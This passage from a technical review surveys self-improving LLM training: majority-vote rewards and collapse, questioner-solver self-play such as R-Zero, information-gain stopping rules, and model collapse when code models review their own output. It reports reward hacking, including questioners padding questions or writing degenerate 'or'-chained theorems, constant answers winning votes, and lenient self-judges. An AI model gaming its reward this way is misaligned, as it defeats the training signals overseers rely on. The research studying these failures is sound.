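The models also differed in how quickly their reward stopped rising. Trained on eight mathematics problems with true answers, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 updates to come within 1% of its highest reward, and by then had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 test problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 updates and gained 10.8 points. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama mostly memorized the answers. Its reasoning supported its final answer much less often than Qwen's did, as rated by a judge model from OpenAI. Lack of variety wasn't the cause, since Llama's responses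 were more varied than Qwen's.

To test whether this mattered, the researchers fine-tuned two versions of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems before reinforcement learning, one with full reasoning and the other with only the final solutions. When rewarded for agreeing with their own majority answers, only the version trained on full reasoning improved substantially. Training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text beforehand increased its gains, but that text wasn't enough without the reasoning examples.

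On this evidence, a majority vote is enough when the model already knows the subject well and its reasoning leads to its answers. But the recipe still uses outside supervision, because the researchers kept only reasoning examples with correct final answers and used true answers to exclude training problems that the model never solved in 16 attempts. Their standard runs stopped after 496 updates, about when Qwen2.5-3B collapsed, so it is unclear how long the improvement would last.

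### Why wrong votes often do little harm

If training on majority votes only strengthened the model's leading answer to each question, it could never correct a wrong one. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already favoured. But when they trained it separately on each of six problems where the reward mostly went to wrong answers, its answers to two other problems became correct. Training directly on those two problems had also corrected them, so their answers may have been easy to change.

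Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found a similar effect on a larger scale. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a majority reward and tested it on 66 hard problems outside the training set. The original model's majority answer had been wrong on all 66. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of them, or 19.7%. Drawing new answers from the same model, with no training, corrects a wrong majority about 7% of the time.

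Their explanation is that training adds up the changes from many questions and applies the sum to one set of weights. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong majority answer therefore has little effect on how the model answers that question. Wrong majority answers do harm only if many of them push the weights in the same direction.

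The mathematics is that of adding vectors. Take $B$ vectors with an average squared length of $s^2$, and let $\rho$ measure how well pairs of them align, with 0 for no shared direction. Then

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\|^2 = B\,s^2\,\big(1 + (B-1)\,\rho\big)$$

When $\rho$ is zero, the length of the sum grows with the square root of $B$. When $\rho$ is positive, it eventually grows in proportion to $B$. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the votes is wrong and each causes an error as large as a typical true contribution. Let $\rho_e$ be the alignment of the errors and $\rho_g$ that of the true contributions. The ratio $R$ of the total error to the true update, counting only error that points in a different direction, is then given by

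$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\,\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

With half the votes wrong and $\rho_g = 0.02$, unaligned errors amount to 29% of the true update in a batch of 256 questions and 10% in a batch of 2,560. If the errors are as well aligned as the true contributions, they stay at about 50% of the true update regardless of batch size.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true labels for the same set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They compared update directions by cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular and −1 for opposite. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the expected update pointing in the true direction. Flipping the same share by a single rule that penalized long correct responses and rewarded short wrong ones cut the cosine to 0.29. At 31%, the update pointed slightly away from the true one. With majority votes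 as labels, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error on all five models, and the errors were no better aligned than those of a random reward.

The agreement holds for single updates, but it doesn't make whole training runs equivalent. After 20 steps, the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points when training rewarded matching the majority vote and by 26.2 points when it rewarded matching the true answer. The accuracy of a vote among 64 answers had risen by only 2.6 points with majority rewards, compared with 9.9 points with true answers. Majority training had mostly brought single answers closer to the accuracy that a vote could already achieve.

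The main comparison also excludes questions on which the model's 16 answers were all correct or all wrong, because rewarding true answers produces no update there. A majority vote can still reward a wrong answer when all 16 are wrong. Including the excluded questions increased the misdirected part of the original model's update from 43% to 75% of the length of the true update, although the estimated average direction hardly changed. These questions include the hardest ones, and the collapse Shafayat reported came soonest on hard problems.

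If a model gives 0 as its boxed answer to every question, its errors are aligned, and no batch size removes them. Wilson's account therefore predicts trouble once such an answer starts winning votes, but it doesn't predict when that will happen. The analysis covers only one trained model, which ran for 26 steps, and leaves out the stage after step 15, when the model's entropy rose sharply. Errors from different steps were slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03 compared with 0.001 for a random reward, so they accumulated a little faster than independent errors would. The model came from the Qwen family, which can improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness.

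### What the remedies bought

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the model gets worse. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with true answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same point on every test set, so a small labelled set was enough to find it. Early stopping keeps the best model but can't improve it further, and on DAPO that model reached about 75% of the supervised result.

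Fixing the labels before training prevents the collapse. The original model's majority answer to each question serves as the answer key throughout training. A model that gives the same answer to every question is then rewarded only where that answer matches the key. In Shafayat's experiment, training remained stable and accuracy was comparable to that achieved with votes taken during training.

But saved votes become less useful as the model changes. In Wilson's run, after 20 steps, the original model's votes were correct on 33% of questions and the current model's on 35%, but the old votes delivered only 63% of the true update, while the current ones delivered 98%. Taking new votes keeps the labels useful, but it also lets changes in the model alter the labels it is trained on.

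Training worked better on easier questions in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments. They saw no collapse when they trained on the easiest third of DAPO for three passes, roughly 1,100 updates, and accuracy came close to what training on the whole set with true answers achieved. They could identify easy questions without labels by choosing those on which the original model's answers agreed most. Training Qwen3-14B-Base on the same questions was also stable. The reward on this subset quickly settled near 0.9, so the model had little to gain from giving the same answer to every question, but also little to learn. Shafayat and colleagues accept that longer training could still end in collapse.

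Zhang and colleagues tried to make the vote harder to exploit. In one method, another model rephrased every question, and the majority answer to each version became the label for the other, so an answer was rewarded only if it matched the majority under different wording. Training was stable on MATH but still collapsed on DAPO, which is unsurprising because a model that answers 0 to everything gives the same answer to both versions. Even on MATH, swapping labels added little. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 81.2% on MATH-500, compared with 80.2% when it trained on both versions and each kept its own majority label.

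Their other method gets the votes from a teacher, a copy of the model that changes more slowly. After each update, the teacher's weights move part of the way towards the current model's, starting at 1% and falling to 0.01%. Training was stable on both datasets. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B-Base trained on the English part of DAPO. The score for ordinary voting evidently comes from before the collapse.

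| Source of the labels | MATH-500 | AMC competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4% | 20.9% |
| Current model's vote | 78.6% | 50.0% |
| Original model's vote | 78.0% | 51.7% |
| Vote on the rephrased question | 78.4% | 51.2% |
| Slow teacher's vote | 80.6% | 54.4% |
| Slow teacher's vote on the rephrased question | 81.6% | 53.8% |
| True answers | 86.6% | 61.8% |

The slow teacher's votes became more accurate during training, while the original model's never did. The gain over ordinary voting was only two to four points, and training on true answers still scored at least five points higher than every alternative. The runs lasted about 300 updates, and by the end the teacher was barely changing. A longer run would show whether a teacher that keeps following its student eventually learns to give the same constant answer.

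## Models that write their own questions

Majority voting removes the need for known answers, but someone still has to supply the questions. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a model write the questions too. They trained one copy of a model, the questioner, to write mathematics problems and another copy, the solver, to answer them.

### Problems that split the vote

The questioner's prompt asks for a new competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver answers each problem ten times. If $p$ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the questioner's reward is

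$$r = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - 2\,\big|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big| - \frac{c}{B}\Big)$$

where $B$ is the number of problems in the batch and $c$ is the number with similar wording, including the problem itself. Before the repetition penalty, a problem on which half the answers agree earns 1, and one on which nine out of ten agree earns 0.2. If a tenth of the batch has similar wording, each of those problems loses 0.1.

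The reward favors problems that the solver gets right about half the time. If the solver is right with probability $p$, its right-or-wrong score has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$. High variance is useful because GRPO, the method used to train both models, updates them based on differences in score.

In each round, the questioner trains for five updates and then writes 8,000 problems. The researchers keep only the problems on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree. The solver then trains on these for 15 updates, using its majority answers as labels. Removing the filter lowered the average score on general reasoning tests from 31.2 to 26.7, and removing the repetition penalty lowered the average on mathematics tests from 49.1 to 45.8.

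But because $p$ measures only agreement, a badly worded problem with two possible readings can split the solver's answers evenly and earn the full reward. The filter also removes the problems with the most agreement, which Shafayat and colleagues found safest to train on.

### Harder problems, less accurate labels

The table combines results from the paper and the *R-Zero* project page. Scores are averages over seven mathematics tests, and the labels are those of the 4-billion-weight model.

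| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Score, Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 | – |
| Correct labels, according to GPT-4o | – | 79% | 69% | 63% | – |
| Correct labels, according to Gemini | – | 71.0% | 56.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |

Most of the gain came in the first round. Even problems from an untrained questioner raised the scores to 44.4 and 51.9. For the larger model, that is about half of the eventual improvement.

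The problems got harder. The solver from round one answered 59% of the first round's problems correctly but only 47% of the third round's. The trend was less clear for the original model, which scored 48.0%, 52.5% and 44.0% on the three sets of 200 problems. As the problems got harder, the majority answer was wrong more often. Estimates from GPT-4o and Gemini differ on how often, but both show a steep fall in the majority answer's accuracy.

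Wrong labels don't fully explain the drop in round four. A model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after one round and the 4-billion-weight model improved for three, though their labels were about equally accurate in every round. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on the model's own text may also reduce variety or amplify its biases. Results were worse when one model filled both roles. Its score peaked at 47.3 after the first round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth, when only about a third of its labels were correct.

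The loop was still useful as preparation for ordinary training. The 4-billion-weight model scored 2.35 points higher when it went through the loop before training on human-labelled problems than when it trained on the labelled problems alone.

### Fifteen rounds

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a questioner-solver loop on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds. Accuracy on held-out MATH problems peaked in round four. They say the decline began in round nine, but their measurements show a clear drop by round eight.

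| | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 8 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 41.6% | 42.3% | 43.0% | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| pass@8 | 73.8% | 74.6% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.6% |
| Distinct correct solutions per problem | 2.70 | 2.74 | 2.64 | 2.09 | 1.41 |

The main text calls this run R-Zero, but the appendix describes a plain in-house loop that checked answers against the true ones and used no question selection or reward shaping. If the appendix is right, wrong majority labels can't explain the decline. R-Zero itself was a separate run, which peaked at 48.7% in round nine and ended at 44.3%. That peak came much later than the peaks in Huang's experiments, so the timing evidently depends on the training settings and the test.

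During the plain run, Wang and colleagues tracked four common warning signs: the variance of the rewards, the entropy of the model's token choices and two measures of variety in wording. All four fluctuated without signalling the decline. The number of distinct correct solutions started falling one round before accuracy, but only slightly, and counting correct solutions requires problems with known answers.

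### Learnable information gain

Wang and colleagues propose a different warning sign, learnable information gain, which measures how much of a round's data is new compared with the previous round's. They compute it in three steps.

1. Train a small language model on the questions and answers from the previous round. They used Pythia-160M, which has 160 million weights, and started from a fresh copy each time.
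2. Use this small model to score the data from both rounds. The score is the average of $-\log P$ per token, where $P$ is the probability the model gave that token, so text that is hard to predict scores high.
3. Subtract the previous round's score from the new round's.

If $D_t$ is the data from round $t$ and $\ell_{t-1}$ is the average score under the model trained on $D_{t-1}$, the gain is

$$C_t = \ell_{t-1}(D_t) - \ell_{t-1}(D_{t-1})$$

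If the old data score 0.80 and the new data 0.95, for example, the gain is 0.15. When the small model fits the old data perfectly, the gain equals

$$C_t = D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) + H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1})$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution that the data in round $t$ come from and $H$ is its entropy, both averaged per token. In the plain run, the gain reached zero in round three, one round before accuracy peaked.

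The gain can be zero even when the data have changed. Suppose the previous round's questions were evenly divided among ten types and the new ones all belong to one of those types. A perfectly fitted model assigns the same probability to every question in both rounds, so the gain is zero although nine types have disappeared. In the formula, the KL divergence of $\log 10$ cancels an equal fall in entropy. The measure also doesn't distinguish useful novelty from noise, because random text is hard to predict and so scores high.

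The stopping rule ends training once the gain is below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. Wang and colleagues tested it on 15-round runs of six methods. These were the plain loop, R-Zero, STaR, Absolute Zero (a similar loop for programming), R-Diverse (a variant of R-Zero that aims for more varied questions) and SPIN, which trains a model to tell human answers from its own. In all six, the gain fell below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

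| Accuracy on MATH | Plain loop | R-Zero | Average of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 15 | 28.9% | 44.3% | 39.0% |
| Stopping on information gain | 43.0% | 47.9% | 46.3% |
| Stopping on held-out accuracy | 43.0% | 48.6% | 47.0% |
| Best round in hindsight | 43.0% | 48.7% | 47.2% |

Most of the benefit came from stopping training early, whichever rule was used. Ordinary early stopping on held-out accuracy did slightly better than the new rule, so the new rule is mainly useful when no labelled problems are available. All these figures are far below the 68% that the untrained model scores on MATH in the paper's main comparison, so the two evaluations must differ, and only changes within a run are informative.

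The six runs used the same base model and the same kind of problem. The warning also came one round before the peak for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH and for Qwen3-4B on programming. But when a run switched from mathematics to programming, the warning from a small model trained on the old task came two rounds late.

Wang and colleagues also use the small model's scores to reweight training. Questions and answers count in proportion to how far their scores exceed the previous round's average, and those below it don't count at all. In a loop based on R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 50.2 over seven mathematics tests without reweighting or the stopping rule, 51.3 with reweighting alone, 52.5 with the stopping rule alone and 53.6 with both. Scores varied by up to about 0.4 between training runs, so both effects look real, and the stopping rule contributed about twice as much as the reweighting.

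### How questioners cheat

A questioner can raise its reward without writing better questions. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tracked R-Zero's questions during training. Their variety, measured by distinct pairs of neighbouring words, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then appeared to recover, but the questions were becoming much longer, and longer texts contain more distinct word pairs.

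The questions also became harder for Qwen3-8B-Base, which got more of them wrong. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the questions' length rather than to deeper reasoning. They didn't compare questions of equal length, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. R-Zero's repetition penalty is based on shared wording, so it may have encouraged the padding, since extra text can make two similar problems look different.

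Their own method, R-Few, gives the questioner between zero and five human-written examples each time it writes a question. The examples come from a random 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. The solver trains on medium-difficulty questions from both this human set and the questioner. Question length and variety stayed roughly constant, while difficulty still rose.

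| Average over nine tests | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of the human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, with all the human data | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 5% of the human data, the larger model slightly outperformed General-Reasoner, a model trained on the full collection, but the smaller one remained well behind. The solver also trained on the human questions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better questioner. Yu and colleagues don't report results for a model trained on those questions alone.

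Checking answers accurately doesn't stop this kind of cheating. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every proof. For each theorem the solver hadn't yet proved, the questioner wrote a related, simpler one. The questioner's reward was higher for theorems the solver proved less often, but zero for those it never proved and for the easiest 30%.

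Late in training, the questioner learned to write long statements made of many clauses joined by "or". More than 80% of its theorems took this form, compared with under 10% of the original ones, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. The solver could prove many of them, which gave it more training data but didn't help it prove more of the original theorems.

To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues multiplied the questioner's reward by a score from a frozen copy of the starting model, which they call the Guide. The Guide rated how relevant each theorem was and how cleanly it was stated. The researchers based its instructions on a trial run, where they looked for bad theorems and told it to mark them down, so its scores depended partly on human judgment. With the Guide, the theorems kept their normal form. The projected share of theorems that the solver would eventually prove rose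 from 65.5% to 67.1%, a small difference given that the projections vary by about 1.1 points.

A simpler precaution is to remove invalid questions before training. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base write short Python programs and predict their output. Their filter ran each program twice and kept it only if it finished and gave the same output both times. With the filter, accuracy rose from 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when the model's predictions were rewarded for agreeing with one another. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under all four combinations of rewards, including those that used the program's real output.

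Accuracy was still 65.1% when the filter let through 20% of the invalid programs, but it was 0.4% when the filter let through 40%. The need for an explicit filter depends on the task. In a toy language where every valid expression has exactly one result, solvers that trained on true answers stayed near their starting accuracy without one.

### New information or a rearrangement

Wang and colleagues give a formal argument that a closed loop can't add information. Let $X$ be the ability the model is meant to acquire, $P_t$ its weights in round $t$, and $I$ the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The model writes its training data using only its weights and random sampling, and neither chance nor the training procedure contains anything further about $X$. Processing a quantity can't increase what it reveals about something else, so

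$$I(P_{t+1};X) \le I(P_t;X)$$

R-Zero's large first-round gain fits this view, since sharpening existing knowledge would produce the same pattern.

The inequality does not account for the computation needed to derive a result. By the same reasoning, a calculator adds no information when it multiplies two large numbers, because the numbers already determine the product. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) accepts that a closed loop creates no new information in this sense, but argues that it can make more of the existing information learnable for a model with limited computing power. The argument relies on tasks that are easier in one direction than in the other. For instance, a model that can differentiate can choose a function, differentiate it and pose the derivative as an integration problem. It already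 knows the answer, and practising on such problems could teach it to integrate.

Liu and colleagues measure learnable information differently from Wang and colleagues. They add up how much easier each token becomes to predict between the model's first encounter with it and the end of training:

$$\sum_i \Big(\log\frac{1}{P_i(z_i)} - \log\frac{1}{P_{\text{end}}(z_i)}\Big)$$

Here $P_i$ is the model just before it trains on token $z_i$, and $P_{\text{end}}$ is the fully trained model. Random text adds little to this sum unless the model memorizes it, because training doesn't make it easier to predict. In a small self-play experiment on programming, the sum fluctuated sharply from round to round instead of growing. A closed loop can in principle produce more learnable material, but this one didn't do so reliably. Liu and colleagues recommend giving the questioner outside documents to build on.

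The inequality and its assumptions don't cover a loop with an outside check. Each verdict from a proof checker can give the model information it hadn't worked out, and new questions lead to new verdicts. Bailey and colleagues provide the best evidence that adding new questions helps. Reinforcement learning on the original theorems alone left 1,346 of them unproved after 4 million attempts. With self-written theorems added, the solver proved almost 10% of those 1,346 after 8 million attempts. The second run was twice as long, but it had made steady progress on these theorems from the beginning.

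An outside check doesn't guarantee a lasting supply of useful questions. In the filtered Python loop of Pu and colleagues, fewer than 1% of the questioner's programs qualified for training late in the run, and learning stalled after about 440 steps. The theorem-proving loop of Bailey and colleagues also had an outside source of material, the 3,323 original theorems. When they stopped showing these to the questioner and also removed the Guide, the questioner still wrote plenty of theorems of suitable difficulty, but the solver did no better than with reinforcement learning alone.

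## Code models that review their own training data

Every loop described so far selects or scores the model's outputs before training on them. Without that step, a model trains on whatever it writes. Researchers have studied this case under the name model collapse.

### Training on everything

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes an early and a late stage of collapse. A model first stops producing the rare kinds of output found in the original data. Later, its outputs vary little and barely resemble that data.

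Rare outputs vanish first because a limited sample can easily miss them. If each generation trains on $M$ samples from the previous one and reproduces their proportions exactly, an output missing from one generation's samples never returns. Shumailov and colleagues show that only one output eventually remains.

Sampling alone, however, removes common outputs slowly. With $M$ samples per generation, the chance that two random outputs differ is multiplied on average by $1 - 1/M$ each generation. If $M$ is 5,000, that chance takes about 3,500 generations to halve. Language models deteriorate much faster, so other errors must matter more.

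Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They had it continue each passage and trained the next generation on the continuations. Later generations predicted real text less well, though the decline was minor when 10% of the original text stayed in the training data. Later generations also produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, and some that the first model would never have produced. The researchers used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, and this probably contributed to the increase in high-probability text.

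In *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*, Herel and Mikolov (2024) updated GPT-2 on each passage right after the model generated it. In one run, the model was repeating the same few phrases by update 100. Collapse happened sooner with higher learning rates and larger models.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that these experiments throw away most or all of the original data. They found that collapse no longer occurs if each generation's output joins the existing data instead of replacing it. The sampling model shows why. If an output has a true frequency of $p$, the variance of its frequency after $n$ generations is roughly

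$$\text{replacing: } \frac{n\,p(1-p)}{M}, \qquad \text{accumulating: at most } \frac{p(1-p)}{M}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\Big)$$

as long as $n$ is much smaller than $M$. With accumulation, the $k$-th batch makes up only $1/k$ of the data when it arrives, so its random error counts for $1/k^2$ as much. After 100 generations, the variance is about 100 times that of the original sample under replacement, but less than 1.65 times under accumulation.

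By 2026, researchers disagreed mostly about the conditions under which collapse occurs. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still calls collapse inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that stability requires a high enough share of real data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. According to *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), a small share of synthetic data does serious harm in some settings but is harmless or even useful in others.

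Researchers also define collapse differently. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as a much larger error than training on the same amount of natural data would produce. By that definition, a falling score alone doesn't establish collapse, because training on human-written data might have lowered the score too.

### Five rounds of self-written code

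Gerstgrasser and colleagues left the filtering of generated data to later work. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) tested several filters on models that write programs. They worry that future models may learn from code that only an AI has approved, since AI tools now both write and review code in public repositories.

They used four models with between 1.1 and 7 billion weights. In each round, a model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, the researchers selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those for 3,000 steps. They compared five policies:

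- No review keeps everything.
- The compile check keeps programs that Python can parse, without running them.
- The quality rules require at least 50 tokens and limit repetition.
- The perplexity rule has the model write 20,000 programs and keeps the quarter that it finds most predictable.
- The yes/no judge also starts from 20,000 programs and keeps the quarter with the highest $\log P(\text{good}) - \log P(\text{bad})$, where the model supplies both probabilities.

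Song and colleagues call the compile check and the quality rules "human gates", although no person took part. They mainly care that these checks stay fixed while the model changes.

The table shows pass@1 for SantaCoder, the smallest model, on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Both add tests for unusual inputs to older benchmarks.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
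|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HumanEval+** | | | | | | |
| No review | 17.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Compile check | 17.1% | 9.1% | 6.7% | 5.5% | 9.8% | 7.9% |
| Quality rules | 17.1% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Perplexity | 17.1% | 7.9% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 6.1% |
| Yes/no judge | 17.1% | 11.0% | 7.9% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 10.4% |
| **MBPP+** | | | | | | |
| No review | 29.4% | 17.2% | 10.8% | 7.4% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
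| Compile check | 29.4% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 8.2% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Quality rules | 29.4% | 18.3% | 5.8% | 3.4% | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| Perplexity | 29.4% | 14.3% | 10.1% | 4.2% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| Yes/no judge | 29.4% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 4.8% | 1.9% | 5.8% |

The other models also finished well below their starting scores under every policy. Each cell gives HumanEval+ first and MBPP+ second.

| After round 5 | StarCoder2-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Code Llama-7B |
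|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 27.4% / 49.2% | 37.2% / 58.2% | 28.7% / 38.8% |
| No review | 10.4% / 17.2% | 4.3% / 8.2% | 13.4% / 21.4% |
| Compile check | 8.5% / 7.4% | 9.8% / 12.7% | 17.1% / 9.0% |
| Quality rules | 9.1% / 9.8% | 8.5% / 9.8% | 11.0% / 13.2% |
| Perplexity | 8.5% / 11.4% | 8.5% / 10.1% | 13.4% / 17.5% |
| Yes/no judge | 12.2% / 6.6% | 12.2% / 7.1% | 15.9% / 14.8% |

Song and colleagues conclude that models collapse fastest without review and that outside checks slow the decline. The final scores don't consistently support this ranking. StarCoder2 and Code Llama scored higher on MBPP+ without review than under any other policy. Averaged over the four models, the yes/no judge had the best HumanEval+ score, at 12.7%, and training without review had the best MBPP+ score, at 12.2%. Many of the differences are also small, and because HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, a score near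 10% has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

The decline is much larger than the noise, and much of it came in the first round. None of the policies checks whether a program gives the right output, which may be why scores fell from the start. By contrast, accuracy in Lin's reinforcement learning with a code grader rose before it collapsed.

### Runnable but wrong

The compile check did keep most programs runnable. Song and colleagues executed 500 generated programs from selected rounds and counted those that ran cleanly or failed only because a library was missing. Without review, this share fell from 55.4% after round one to 34.6% after round five. With the compile check, it was 88.2% after round one and 89.4% after round ten.

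These figures somewhat overstate the quality of the programs. Only about 12% of the programs from the compile-checked runs ran without error. Most of the rest stopped at a missing library, and they may have contained other mistakes, because Python executes nothing after a failed import unless the program handles the error. The compile check also doesn't test whether a program solves the right problem, and under it SantaCoder's MBPP+ score had dropped to 3.4% by round five.

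Song and colleagues describe the yes/no judge as a rubber stamp whose acceptance scores rose while correctness fell. Their tables don't include those scores, only the share of programs accepted, which the yes/no rule fixes at 25%. Under the perplexity rule, the accepted share for SantaCoder rose from 16.7% to 23.5% as its MBPP+ score fell from 14.3% to 3.2%. The share also rose for Qwen2.5-Coder and Code Llama, but not for StarCoder2. The perplexity rule also keeps at most a quarter of the programs, so the rise is weak evidence that the judge became more lenient. The score inflation in Meta-Rewarding and the false acceptances in Zhou's experiment are clearer cases.

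### When a judge stops filtering

The theory treats review as reweighting, as in the generation-verification gap, where the weight is the judge's probability $r(c)$ of accepting program $c$. If the model writes $c$ with probability $P(c)$ for a given prompt, the accepted programs follow $Q(c) = P(c)\,r(c)/Z$, where $Z$ is the overall share accepted. If the judge accepts every program the model might write with the same probability $\kappa$, then $Z = \kappa$ and $Q(c) = P(c)$, so training on the accepted programs is the same as training on all of them.

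The result requires the acceptance rate to be constant, but not necessarily high. A judge that accepts 30% of programs at random doesn't favor any program over another either. The theorem doesn't show that a self-judge will reach constant acceptance. Song and colleagues let $\kappa$ differ between prompts but keep the mix of prompts fixed, and they compare ideal training on the full distributions rather than on finite samples. They also assume that the same weights write and judge the programs, but the proof doesn't use this assumption. A compile check also stops filtering once every program compiles, but it starts rejecting programs again if the model gets worse. A self-judge might not, because its standard may have shifted along with the model.

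A judge that accepts nearly every program barely raises the accuracy of the training data, even if it rejects only wrong programs. If a share $a$ of the programs is correct and such a judge accepts a share $Z$, accuracy among the accepted programs is $a/Z$. With 10% correct and 95% accepted, accuracy rises only from 10% to 10.5%.

Song and colleagues also prove when self-review is safe. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the self-judge's and the outside check's acceptance probabilities on any program, and $z$ the smallest share that the outside check accepts for any prompt. Then

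$$\sum_c \big|\,Q_{\text{self}}(c) - Q_{\text{outside}}(c)\,\big| \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{z}$$

The sum is 0 when the two judges select identically and 2 when their selections don't overlap. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 0.2 if the outside check accepts half the programs but 1.0 if it accepts a tenth. The same error in judging can therefore make the two selections differ more as good programs become rarer.

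In the equations, the model that best fits its own unfiltered output is the model itself, so training without a judge should leave it unchanged. The drop in scores must come from something the equations leave out.

### Why a model changes when it imitates itself

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) identified two causes of change in a simpler loop. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B answered the same 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on its unfiltered answers.

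If the model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the average update is zero:

$$\sum_y P(y)\,\nabla \log P(y) = \sum_y \nabla P(y) = \nabla \sum_y P(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Each sampled answer shifts the weights to make that answer more likely, but these shifts cancel on average because the probabilities must add up to 1. With a finite sample, the weights still change randomly, in no consistent direction.

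The standard loop broke this condition in two ways. It trained on each answer twice, which pulls the model towards the one answer it happened to give. It also used top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach 95%. When one token has a probability of at least 95%, the sampler always picks it, and training then pushes its probability towards 100%. The sampler had only one token to pick from at 73% of tokens at first and 90% after five rounds.

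Sumit and colleagues tested both causes by measuring how much of its entropy the model kept per round on the answers it wrote.

| Entropy kept per round | Two passes over each answer | One pass |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p sampling | 79.5% | 94.4% |
| Exact sampling | 85.6% | 100.3% |

With both changes, entropy stayed flat for as long as the researchers tracked it, though they ran each exact-sampling version only once. Training twice on a random half of the answers takes the same number of steps as a single pass over all of them, but the model then kept only 88.1% of its entropy per round, so the benefit of a single pass didn't come just from taking fewer steps.

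These causes could also have contributed to the code models' decline. At any batch size above one, 3,000 training steps go through the 5,000 programs more than once. SantaCoder's training loss was about 0.05 in most rounds, which means it assigned each token an average probability of roughly 95%. Either the model had nearly memorized the programs, or it was writing very predictable ones.

### More confident without knowing more

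In the trivia loop, the model's accuracy on 600 multiple-choice exam questions hardly changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7% over five rounds. This result may differ from those of the code models partly because each round involved about 375 updates instead of 3,000. The tests also differ, since one mistake can ruin a whole program, while on a multiple-choice question the model only has to pick an option.

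The model's confidence did change. Sumit and colleagues separate two aspects of it. One is the overall level, which a temperature $T$ can adjust after training:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's raw score for option $i$. A higher $T$ lowers confidence without changing which option ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. The other aspect is discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

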